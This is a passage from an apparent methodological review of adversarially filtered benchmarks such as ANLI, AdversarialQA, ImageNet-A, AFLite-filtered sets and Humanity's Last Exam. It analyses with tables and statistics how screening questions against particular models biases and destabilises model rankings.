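| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | 86.7% | 0.0%* | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| BERT: plus round 1 | 86.3% | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| BERT: plus rounds 1 and 2 | 86.3% | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa: plus FEVER | 90.6% | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa: plus FEVER, round 1 | 90.9% | 68.7% | 19.3%* | 22.0% |
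| RoBERTa: plus FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 91.0% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4%* |

Training on first-round data raised BERT's second-round score by 3.7 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 4.9, even though it raised RoBERTa's first-round score by almost 15 points and left its MNLI score practically unchanged. This is probably because the data turned RoBERTa into the second-round adversary. In the formula's terms, RoBERTa gained correct answers that the adversary also had. Someone who judged the training data by second-round scores alone would conclude that it helps BERT and harms RoBERTa. The pattern is weaker in the third round, where second-round data raised BERT's score by 4.1 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 1.6, a drop small enough to be noise.

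AdversarialQA is a cleaner test than ANLI because its three sets differ mainly in the adversary. Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa first on SQuAD alone, then on SQuAD plus the training questions from all three adversarial collections. The figures are F1 scores.

| Test questions | BERT, SQuAD only | RoBERTa, SQuAD only | BERT, all data | RoBERTa, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (no adversary) | 86.9 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
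| Collected against BiDAF | 60.5 | 64.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Collected against BERT | 35.9 | 43.5 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Collected against RoBERTa | 28.9 | 26.7 | 54.2 | 52.7 |

The BiDAF questions can serve as a reference point because neither BERT nor RoBERTa was the adversary. When both models are trained on SQuAD alone, RoBERTa leads BERT by 3.8 points on these questions. Its lead doubles to 7.6 points on the questions that beat BERT, but it trails by 2.2 points on the questions that beat RoBERTa.

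Training on all the data narrows these differences but does not remove the reversal. RoBERTa now leads 65.1 to 62.2 on BERT's questions and trails 52.7 to 54.2 on its own. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each model class may have inherent weaknesses. The figures support this better for RoBERTa than for BERT. RoBERTa's lead is no larger on BERT's questions (2.9 points) than on BiDAF's (3.1), so BERT no longer appears to be at a particular disadvantage on the questions written to fool it.

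These scores are averages over ten training runs and vary by about one point from run to run, so training luck is unlikely to explain the last reversal. But every run was tested on the same 1,000 questions, and a gap of 1.5 points could disappear on a different 1,000. It is also unclear which model should be ahead. BERT leads slightly on SQuAD in the table, where Bartolo and colleagues accepted one answer per question, but the RoBERTa model that served as the adversary beat its BERT counterpart by 93.6 to 90.3 on the original SQuAD validation set.

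Two models and three adversaries make a small sample. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 adversaries to filter existing datasets and also found that the ranking of models depended on which adversary was used.

### Retraining the same model

Part of the adversary's disadvantage comes from chance. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe produce models that answer some questions differently. When researchers collect the questions that one run gets wrong, they include some that another run would get right.

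To measure how much this matters, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their adversary models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then tested the new copies on the questions the original had answered incorrectly.

| Model | Original, EM | Retrained, EM (development set) | Retrained, EM (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
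| BiDAF | 0.0 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 15.7 | 16.1 |

The retrained copies should be about as accurate as the originals on ordinary questions, so m is close to a, and the formula becomes s = (a − c) / (1 − a). This is the share of the original's errors that an equally able twin avoids. The experiment therefore isolates the part of the selection effect that belongs to a single training run. That part was between about a tenth and a fifth of the questions, judged by exact match. F1 also rose, from about 5 to between 20 and 30. (The originals had a little F1 because a partly correct answer could still count as a loss for the model.)

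A ranking should never include the model that the questions were collected against, because it would score up to 20 points below the same model retrained with a different random seed. A new model's score should be compared with the retrained model's score instead of with zero. For example, a model that scores 18% on the questions collected against BERT has done no better than BERT would with a different random seed.

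The retrained copies still failed on 80 to 89% of the questions. Some of those failures will reflect the model's design or training data, and others will come from questions that are hard for every model. Retraining alone cannot separate the two. A human checker picked at random gave the exact reference answer to only 59 to 64% of the test questions, depending on the adversary.

The reversals between BERT and RoBERTa in AdversarialQA must come from this remaining part of the effect. That comparison used only retrained copies, so the original models' chance errors could not lower the scores. Bartolo and colleagues recommend using ensembles of adversaries to reduce the dependence on one training run. An ensemble of copies that share a design would reduce that dependence, but it would not remove the bias against the design.

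### ImageNet-A above and below its adversary

ImageNet-A applies the same kind of selection to photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each downloaded image and discarded the image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and chose the final images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 entered the dataset. The full set has 7,500 images, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

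A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17%, where chance is 0.5%. Retraining therefore recovered far less accuracy than it did in AdversarialQA, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The filter required two networks to fail on ten crops, with low confidence in the right answer, so it probably let through few errors that were specific to one training run.

If models' errors are nested, meaning that a stronger model gets right everything a weaker one does, the formula gives almost the same "knee" that Taori and colleagues found at ResNet-50's level of accuracy. For a model weaker than the adversary, c equals m and the score is zero. For a stronger model, c equals a and the score is (m − a) / (1 − a). Each extra point of accuracy then raises the score by 1 / (1 − a) points, which is ten points if the adversary's accuracy is 90%.

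Taori and colleagues observed at least eight. Hendrycks and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. The agreement is therefore good, although it can only be rough because the ImageNet-A images came from other websites. Taori and colleagues attribute most of the bend to the filtering. To judge whether a model did better on ImageNet-A than its ordinary accuracy would predict, they had to fit one line to the models below ResNet-50 and another to those above it.

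An adversarial benchmark works best when errors are nested, meaning that a stronger model fails only on examples that weaker models also fail on. Models stronger than the adversary then appear in the right order, with exaggerated gaps, and models weaker than it all score zero. Real errors nest imperfectly, and the exceptions determine the ranking among the weaker models. AlexNet scores 56.5% on ImageNet and ResNet-18 scores 69.8%, but on ImageNet-A AlexNet leads by 1.77% to 1.15%. VGG16, another older design, scores 2.63% on ImageNet-A, higher than ResNet-34 (1.87%) and the retrained ResNet-50 (2.17%), although its ImageNet score of 71.6% is lower than theirs (73.3% and 76.1%).

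The differences are small. AlexNet's lead over ResNet-18 is fewer than 50 images out of 7,500, though that is still more than sampling error would normally produce. A plausible explanation is that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, as smaller versions of ResNet-50, share more of its mistakes than AlexNet and VGG16 do.

The order looks more sensible among stronger models. ResNet-101 scores 4.72% and ResNet-152 scores 6.05%, which matches their order on ImageNet. Both belong to the same family as the adversary, ResNet-50, but their scores still rose once they were more accurate than it.

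This favourable result may not carry over to text. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their images, which fool weaker and stronger networks alike, with adversarially filtered language datasets, where examples that fooled BERT did not reliably fool even the weaker GPT-1. If errors in language tasks are less nested, two language models of similar accuracy can differ more in how many errors they share with the adversary, and the ranking condition allows more reversals.

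### Different without being better

The formula supports Bowman and Dahl's warning that adversarial test sets reward developers for building models that are "different without being better". Any model beats the adversary if it correctly answers even one of the questions the adversary missed.

A developer competing against other models can raise m − c in two ways. The first is to answer more questions correctly overall, including more of those the adversary gets wrong. The second is to give up questions the adversary gets right in return for questions it gets wrong, as happens when model 2 replaces model 1 in the worked example. Model 2 gains 40 correct answers among the adversary's errors and loses 100 elsewhere, yet its leaderboard score is 20 points higher, because losses on the discarded questions cannot lower the score.

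BERT was the adversary in ANLI's first round, and its answer is wrong on every question in that round's test set. Each question has three possible labels, so a program that ran the same copy of BERT, ruled out its answer and picked one of the other two labels at random would score 50% on average. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6% on that test set. On an ordinary pool of questions where BERT is right 80% of the time, the program would average 10%.

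If a developer makes a model's errors less like the adversary's while keeping its accuracy constant, its score can rise, but without deliberate targeting it is unlikely to rise above m, the score the model would get if the errors were independent. To exceed m, the model would have to do better on the questions the adversary missed than on the ones the adversary got right, and questions that one model gets wrong tend to be harder for others too. Model 2 could rise from 60% to 78% in this way, and model 1 from 40% to 84%, so a model whose errors start out similar to the adversary's can still gain a lot.

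It is less clear how easily a developer could gain that advantage. Bowman and Dahl's example is a model whose training text avoids everything the adversary trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues came close to testing this idea on images. They first trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of scenes that other researchers had found to produce quite different internal features, to see whether its errors would be less correlated with those used to select images for ImageNet-A. After further training on ImageNet, the network scored 1.56% on ImageNet-A, below the ordinary ResNet-50's 2.17%. Starting with different data gave no advantage, perhaps because the last stage of training used the same data as the adversary, or because the network's design mattered more than its initial training.

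Starting instead from a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories and roughly ten times as much data raised the score to 11.41%. The more varied training could have made the network better at recognising objects or made its errors less like ResNet-50's. Either change would raise the ImageNet-A score, so telling them apart requires measuring the network's accuracy on unfiltered images.

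## Experiments that change the adversary and track the ranking

Published sets such as ANLI and ImageNet-A leave out the examples their adversaries got right, so users cannot see how the same models would rank on the full pool. Phang and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering existing datasets. They ranked 18 models on each complete dataset, filtered it 18 times with a different model as the adversary each time, and ranked all 18 again on the remaining examples.

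### How AFLite removes easy examples

The filtering algorithm was AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it to clean up a large collection of pronoun puzzles. In one puzzle, a monkey loves to play with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting, and the reader has to say which objects "them" refers to. A model can get this right without understanding the scene, by matching the pleasant word "exciting" to the objects the monkey loved. AFLite can detect shortcuts like this without a researcher having to think of them first:

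1. Train the adversary on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside.
2. Run the adversary on every other example and save its *representation* of the example, the list of numbers the network computes just before it chooses an answer.
3. Split the examples at random into two parts. On one part, train a linear classifier, a simple model that only computes weighted sums of those numbers, to predict the correct answers. Then have it predict the answers in the other part. Do this for 64 random splits.
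4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they score at least 0.75.
6. Train new classifiers on what is left and repeat, until a round finds fewer examples to remove than the fixed number or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

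Sakaguchi and colleagues used RoBERTa as the adversary and removed up to 500 puzzles per round, which cut about 47,000 puzzles to 12,282.

An example is easy for the adversary if a linear classifier can predict the answer from the adversary's representation. AFLite repeats the filtering because new classifiers, trained without the most obvious cues, can pick up weaker ones. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, compared AFLite on SNLI with a single pass by one model that kept the same number of examples. RoBERTa scored 72.1% after the single pass and 62.6% after AFLite.

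AFLite removes examples that simple classifiers reliably label correctly from the adversary's representations. Because it doesn't directly select the adversary's errors, the adversary can still score above zero on the remaining examples, and the selection formula doesn't apply exactly. A model that finds the same examples easy as the adversary does should still lose more accuracy than others.

The original AFLite filters a dataset before the split into training and test examples, so models also train on filtered data. Phang and colleagues wanted to alter only the test, so they trained all the models they compared on the complete, unfiltered training set. The classifiers used for filtering learned only from training examples, but in each round they also predicted the answers to the test examples. Phang and colleagues removed a test example if at least 48 of the 64 classifiers got it right,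 with no limit on removals per round. In most cases the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples.

### Eighteen models in two roles

The 18 models came from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. The weakest was a MiniBERTa trained on about a million words, and the largest was a DeBERTa with about 1.5 billion parameters. Each model served as both an adversary and an evaluated model, which gives 324 pairs per dataset.

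The four datasets were MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. None had been through an adversarial step before. The test examples came from each dataset's validation set, a held-out part with published answers.

Phang and colleagues trained each model separately as a test subject and as an adversary. They trained the test subjects on the full training set, in three runs with different random seeds. They trained the adversaries on only 10% of the NLI training examples or 5,000 of the multiple-choice ones, again in three versions, and averaged the results over all these runs. A model tested on its "own" filtered set is therefore never the exact copy that did the filtering, so any disadvantage it has comes from the underlying pretrained model and not from random variation in one training run.

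### Lower scores and a changing order

Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. On the examples left after filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest of the 18 models, none scored above 45%. With strong adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on both NLI datasets, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models scored far above chance even with the strongest adversary. Phang and colleagues suggest that these two datasets were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers found fewer easy examples to remove.

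The weakest models, the MiniBERTas and the smaller BERT, were a small exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb and get the examples that break those rules wrong. Those examples stay in the dataset when the adversary is weak, but a strong adversary answers them correctly, which removes them.

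The ranking changed with the adversary on all four datasets, even excluding cases where a model was tested on data filtered using that same model. It changed most on MNLI and SNLI under strong adversaries. On the multiple-choice datasets, the better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the adversary.

The NLI rankings were also more fragile from the start, because the top models' scores were so close that a small disturbance could reorder them. On the full datasets, the seven models with the best averages were only 1.7 points apart on MNLI and 1.9 on SNLI, compared with 3.9 on SocialIQA and 13.2 on Cosmos QA.

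A changed ranking could be better than the original. Le Bras and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate models' abilities by rewarding shortcuts, and offer filtered sets as improved benchmarks. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) make a similar argument about rankings in *How Robust are Model Rankings*. They tested ten models on judging whether film reviews were positive, and scored each review by how often simple classifiers using RoBERTa's representations got it right. When they gave harder reviews more weight and deducted points for wrong answers, eight of the ten models changed position. They concluded that plain accuracy had ranked the models badly.

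The experiment with 18 adversaries gives a reason to doubt this reading. If filtering revealed the true ranking by removing shortcuts, different strong adversaries should produce roughly the same ranking, but on the NLI datasets they did not. At most one of the conflicting rankings can be right, and we can't tell which from the filtered scores.

This instability could come from bias against models that resemble the adversary, from sampling noise if the scores are so close that chance determines the order, or from labels that people disagree on.

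### Bias against the adversary's relatives

The best evidence for bias comes from Phang and colleagues, who compared each model's rank on the full dataset with its rank on the set filtered with its own pretrained version. Almost every model ranked lower on the filtered set, usually by several places, and none ranked higher on any of the four datasets. The only models that did not fall were the weakest, which were already at or near the bottom.

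Noise alone cannot explain this pattern. If filtering shuffled the models at random, the top ones would tend to fall because they have little room to rise, but a model ranked 14th of 18 would rise more often than it fell. No model rose when it supplied the filter, even in the lower half of the ranking, so the filter must put the model that supplied it at a disadvantage.

An earlier experiment shows the same bias, although the ranking didn't change. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three adversaries, then trained and tested three models on each version. ESIM, a neural network that predates BERT, used different word representations as an adversary than as a tested model. The figures are validation accuracies.

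| Model | Full SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |

RoBERTa ranks first and ESIM last in every column, but the gaps depend heavily on the adversary. RoBERTa leads BERT by 4.2 points on the set filtered with ESIM, 9.6 on the set filtered with BERT, and 5.6 on the set filtered with RoBERTa. BERT leads ESIM by 13.2 points on the ESIM-filtered set and 7.6 on the BERT-filtered set. Both leads are widest when the weaker model of the pair is the adversary. These three models are far enough apart that the bias never reversed a ranking, but a shift of the same size would change several places among 18 models, many of them nearly tied.

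Their results on ImageNet fit less well. The adversary was EfficientNet-B7, a strong image classifier, and the tested models included smaller EfficientNets and several ResNets, an older and unrelated family. The first two columns below give accuracy on ordinary validation images, and the last gives accuracy after training and testing on filtered images.

| Model | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on a random 40% | Trained and tested on the filtered 40% |
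|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (adversary) | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

Between the first and last columns, the adversary loses 20.9 points and ResNet-50 loses 29.1, the opposite of what bias against the adversary would produce. Much of that difference arises because having less training data hurts the ResNets more. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because their training sets are the same size. The adversary still loses the least there (15.3 points), but its smaller relative B0 loses 19.4, slightly more than either ResNet. In this comparison, filtering didn't change the ranking of the eight models that Le Bras and colleagues tested.

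This result comes from one adversary on one dataset, and the adversary was also the best model, but it suggests that AFLite doesn't always penalise the adversary's family. Phang and colleagues' results on text are better evidence of the effect of filtering a test, because their models didn't train on filtered data.

### Scores too close to order

Phang and colleagues suggest that the changing order may be partly noise. As the adversary gets stronger, models can only guess on a larger share of the remaining examples, and models that are all guessing have no true order.

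Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics needed to judge how serious this is. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a score of 40% on 1,000 questions is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side, so the model's accuracy on the larger pool of questions could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 43%.

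The difference between two such models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If the scores are treated as separate samples, they have to differ by about 4.3 points before the difference is clear. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because two models tend to get the same questions wrong and the effect of this shared difficulty cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the required difference drops to about 3 points.

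Suppose 18 models are spread evenly between 35% and 45% on a filtered set of 1,000 questions. Neighbours are 0.6 points apart. For the test to separate two models reliably, they must be six places apart if they are compared question by question, or eight if they are not. Any two neighbours have more than a one in three chance of appearing in the wrong order. A different adversary leaves a different set of questions, so the order in the middle of the table would change even if no adversary were biased against any model.

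The full MNLI validation set has about 10,000 examples, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is only 0.3 points. A ten-point spread among 18 models is therefore much stronger evidence of their order on the full set than on the filtered one. But even on the full set, a 0.3-point gap between two of the top models is uncertain, so some of the apparent changes in rank may be partly due to luck in the original ranking.

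The differences between the datasets support the noise explanation. The models' ranking was least stable on MNLI and SNLI, where scores ended up close to chance, and more stable on the multiple-choice sets, where they were further from it. Averaging over several training runs reduces the noise from training, but not the noise from having a limited number of questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured the noise in comparisons between all pairs of models on several tests. It points out that the uncertainty of a comparison depends on which two models are compared, so one error bar per model generally can't settle every comparison on a leaderboard. A claim that an adversary reversed the ranking of two models should therefore include the uncertainty of that comparison.

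### Questions that people disagree about

Filtering also changed how much people agreed on the labels. Five people had labelled each validation example in MNLI and SNLI, and the official label is the one that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues calculated the average agreement among the individual labels before and after filtering.

| Adversary | Agreement, remaining MNLI examples | Agreement, remaining SNLI examples |
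|---|---|---|
| None (full set) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa (weakest) | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large (strongest) | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement was around 90% on the examples that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model was the adversary. Le Bras and colleagues found the same decline on SNLI, reported as human performance, which fell from 88.1% to 77.8% when RoBERTa was the adversary.

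Agreement on a single example can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, because at least three of the five people must have chosen the official label. An average of 73.2% therefore means that at least a third of the remaining examples were decided by three votes to two.

Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were ambiguous, difficult enough for people to make mistakes, or mislabelled. Two studies that collected many more labels suggest that much of the disagreement is real. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, using a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If people differed only through carelessness, their ratings should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one statistical model with a single cluster and another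 that allowed several, then checked both against ratings they had held back.

Most pairs had one cluster of ratings, but for 20% a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. These second clusters generally appeared in the held-back ratings too, so they were not flukes. One disagreement was over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. In a further test, ratings varied more when people saw a whole paragraph than when they saw a single sentence, though reading more may also have made the raters less careful.

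Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, studied examples where annotators had split three to two, and collected the 100 labels per example that Madaan and colleagues later used. The new majority overturned 32% of those MNLI labels. If the narrow majorities that survive filtering are typical, more annotators would change at least 11% of the labels in the hardest MNLI set (32% of the third of examples with three-to-two splits), compared with only 5% in the full set. The true share in the hardest set could be higher because filtering concentrates bad labels.

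Disputed labels can change a ranking without any filtering. Nie, Zhou and Bansal scored the same answers from nine models on 1,514 disputed SNLI examples twice, first against the official labels and then against the majority of the 100 new labels for each example. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, rose from sixth place to third, scoring 71.5% on the old labels and 78.1% on the new ones. The large XLNet model dropped from second to fourth. On the disputed MNLI examples, the order hardly changed, but the models in third to sixth place finished within 0.4 points of one another.

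These results make disputed labels a plausible cause of unstable rankings, but Phang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They showed separately that filtering concentrates disputed examples and that it changes the models' ranking. Testing the link would require relabeling the filtered examples, or dropping those with narrow majorities, and checking whether the rankings from different adversaries became more similar. The ranking also changed on the multiple-choice sets, for which they had no comparable labels.

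Disputed labels probably also worsen the other two problems, noise and bias. Nie, Zhou and Bansal found that accuracy falls from about 90% where people agree to around 50% where they disagree most, and that some models do no better there than a simple baseline. A test full of such examples pushes scores closer together, which makes the ranking noisier. Disputed labels may add to the bias, as in human-written sets, by taking points from models that resolve ambiguities the way the adversary did.

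Phang and colleagues object to scoring low-agreement examples as if one answer were simply correct. They think such examples can still be useful, and suggest collecting more labels and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

### Human-written tests and the workshop version

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on the validation sets of ANLI and AdversarialQA, where people wrote the questions. They trained the models on MNLI and SNLI for ANLI and on SQuAD for AdversarialQA, so the training data contained no adversarial examples.

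About half the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round, while the stronger ones did significantly better. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models clearly beat it. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance in both rounds, as it had in the original ANLI results. On AdversarialQA, nearly all the models exceeded 20 F1, and the stronger ones again tended to do better.

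These results support a limited use of human-written sets for ranking models. The sets can identify models much stronger than the adversary, and the first round of ANLI separated the stronger half of the models from the weaker half. The later rounds provide almost no information about how to rank models that score at chance. Guessing on 1,000 questions gives a score between about 30% and 36% in 95% of cases, so differences within that range don't show which model is better.

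Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about human-written sets. Few such sets are available to study because they are expensive to collect, and only two of the 18 models (BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large) had served as adversaries. Neither is among the strongest models in the study, and in the filtering experiments the strongest adversaries distorted the rankings most. The results therefore cannot show whether a human-written set collected against a stronger model would distort the rankings in the same way.

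The study has two versions with different conclusions. In the 2021 preprint, Phang and colleagues call the findings on filtering mixed and say adversarial construction can be a viable way to make harder benchmarks, provided researchers test a wide range of models and don't judge a dataset's difficulty by the adversary's own score. They presented the work again at a workshop in 2022, in a one-page abstract that adds a third method, TextFooler, which swaps words in an existing example for near-synonyms until the model changes its answer.

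According to the abstract, all three methods can make tests harder, the resulting rankings can be unstable, and researchers should "tread carefully". The abstract gives no separate figures for TextFooler, so it is unclear how much that method contributes to the instability. Word swaps can also change a sentence's meaning, making its label wrong.

### Evidence from newer models

All 18 models date from 2021 or earlier, and most read a text and pick a label instead of writing an answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with current language models in both roles, but several studies have tested parts of it.

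*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how biasing a prompt set against one model affects the ranking. It used Arena-Hard, a set of prompts on which models compete in pairs, with chess-style Elo ratings. The researchers added extra copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly against other models, favouring those on which it did worst. The top-ranked model then fell in the Elo ranking, although no model had changed. Because the prompts were deliberately chosen to hurt one model, the result shows how much selection can distort a ranking, but not how much it usually does.

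Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed the items that Haiku answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% under the same conditions. As with HellaSwag, the filter had removed only the cues that the model used for filtering could exploit.

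Haiku's score also illustrates the adversary's artificial disadvantage. It ranked below Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that picked option A on 92% of the items and scored 29.2%. The disadvantage does not seem to have affected Haiku's related models much. After Ovcharov corrected the scores for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had the fourth-largest advantage over chance of 18 models. Sonnet is stronger than Haiku, which may have outweighed any disadvantage from resembling it. All these scores measure how well a model can guess without the question, so they do not rank models by legal ability.

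Rankings have been much more stable when several models had to agree before a question was removed. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes *SMART filtering*, which drops most of the questions that seven large models from different developers all answer correctly with high confidence, as well as near-duplicates and questions that all seven can answer from the options alone. This removed between 34% and 69% of the questions in three multiple-choice benchmarks, and accuracy fell for every model in the published comparison.

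The order of 29 models barely changed after filtering. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.95 to 0.98, and even at 0.95, only about 10 of the 406 pairs of models swap places. This is partly because removing a question that every model gets right lowers each model's number of correct answers by one, which doesn't change their order. The scores also stayed spread out. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2-72B led Gemma-7B by 32 points before filtering and 35 after.

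*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports similar stability for questions chosen because they lie near the limits of what models can do. Subsets chosen with one generation of Qwen models and tested on another reproduced the full benchmark's ranking, with a tau between 0.97 and 1. Both studies suggest that making a test harder doesn't have to change the ranking. Neither study selected questions based on a single model's errors, so they don't contradict what Phang and colleagues found.

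SMART filtering also offers some outside evidence on which ranking is better. Its developers compared models' benchmark scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. After filtering, the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on ARC, a set of science questions, but barely changed on the other two benchmarks.

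## Test questions screened against several large language models

SMART filtering drops a question only when all seven of its models answer it correctly. Several recent benchmarks use a much stricter rule for new questions from human experts, rejecting a question if any model on a panel answers it correctly. The panel works like a single adversary model that is right whenever any member is right. The selection formula implies that every member would score zero on the finished test, and that any other model's score would depend on how much its correct answers overlap with the panel's combined correct answers.

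Screening against a panel of models gives some protection against the quirks of any one of them. A question that confuses only GPT-4o will be excluded because another model will answer it correctly. But a panel worsens the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl warn about, because one capable model is enough to remove a skill from the test. If one of four models can read ancient scripts and the others can't, most questions about ancient scripts will still disappear.

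### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

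In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), software tested each question on a panel of models before its writer could submit it. The panel consisted of GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. Questions without an image, about 86% of the exam, were also tested on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Writers could submit a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question was allowed one correct answer, since a model might have guessed it.

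The writers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the panel's screening. Human reviewers with graduate degrees then cut these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set. The two organisations and their contributors later published a version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It adds that if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by altering the number of answer options. Because the writers responded to the panel as they worked, HLE is a case of model-in-the-loop collection and not just of filtering a finished pool.

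### What the panel's own scores measure

The panel's members scored low when the exam came out, but not zero.

| Model | On the panel? | Accuracy on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% ± 0.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% ± 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% ± 0.8 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% ± 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% ± 1.2 |

The *Nature* version says these low scores are partly by design. It attributes the points the models did get to noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second run or guess a multiple-choice answer. The organisers chose to leave such questions in. They warn that the models' true floor on the exam is unknown and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

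This explanation implies that scores on the screened questions can be misleading for ranking the panel's members against each other. Suppose two models each answer half of a large pool of questions correctly, but the first always gets the same half right while the second has an even chance on every question. If each model screens the pool for itself, the first will score 0% on the remaining questions and the second about 50%. On the short-answer questions, a panel member can score only where its answers vary from run to run.

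About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a program that guessed at random on those and left the rest blank could score up to 4.8%, slightly more than three of the four panel members in the table. BERT and RoBERTa also scored below chance on ANLI.

The order within the panel is still plausible. The top model, o1, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 83.3% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4o. A stronger model can probably get more of the hard questions right at least some of the time. But the size of the gap on HLE is hard to interpret, because some of it may reflect how consistent the two models are.

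### Panel members against outsiders at launch

Screening lowers the scores of only the models on the panel, so it should give other models a relative advantage. If a model outside the panel still scores below a panel model, that ranking is fairly reliable, but if it scores higher, its lead might come from the screening.

Phan and colleagues tested a few models that had not been used to screen the questions. Grok 2, from xAI, scored about 3%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored between 6% and 7%. Both scored below o1, and there is little reason to doubt that o1 was the better model on questions of this kind. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, matched o1 within the margin of error. Because the questions had been screened against o1 but not R1, the tie suggests that o1 would have scored higher than R1 on a fresh set of expert questions.

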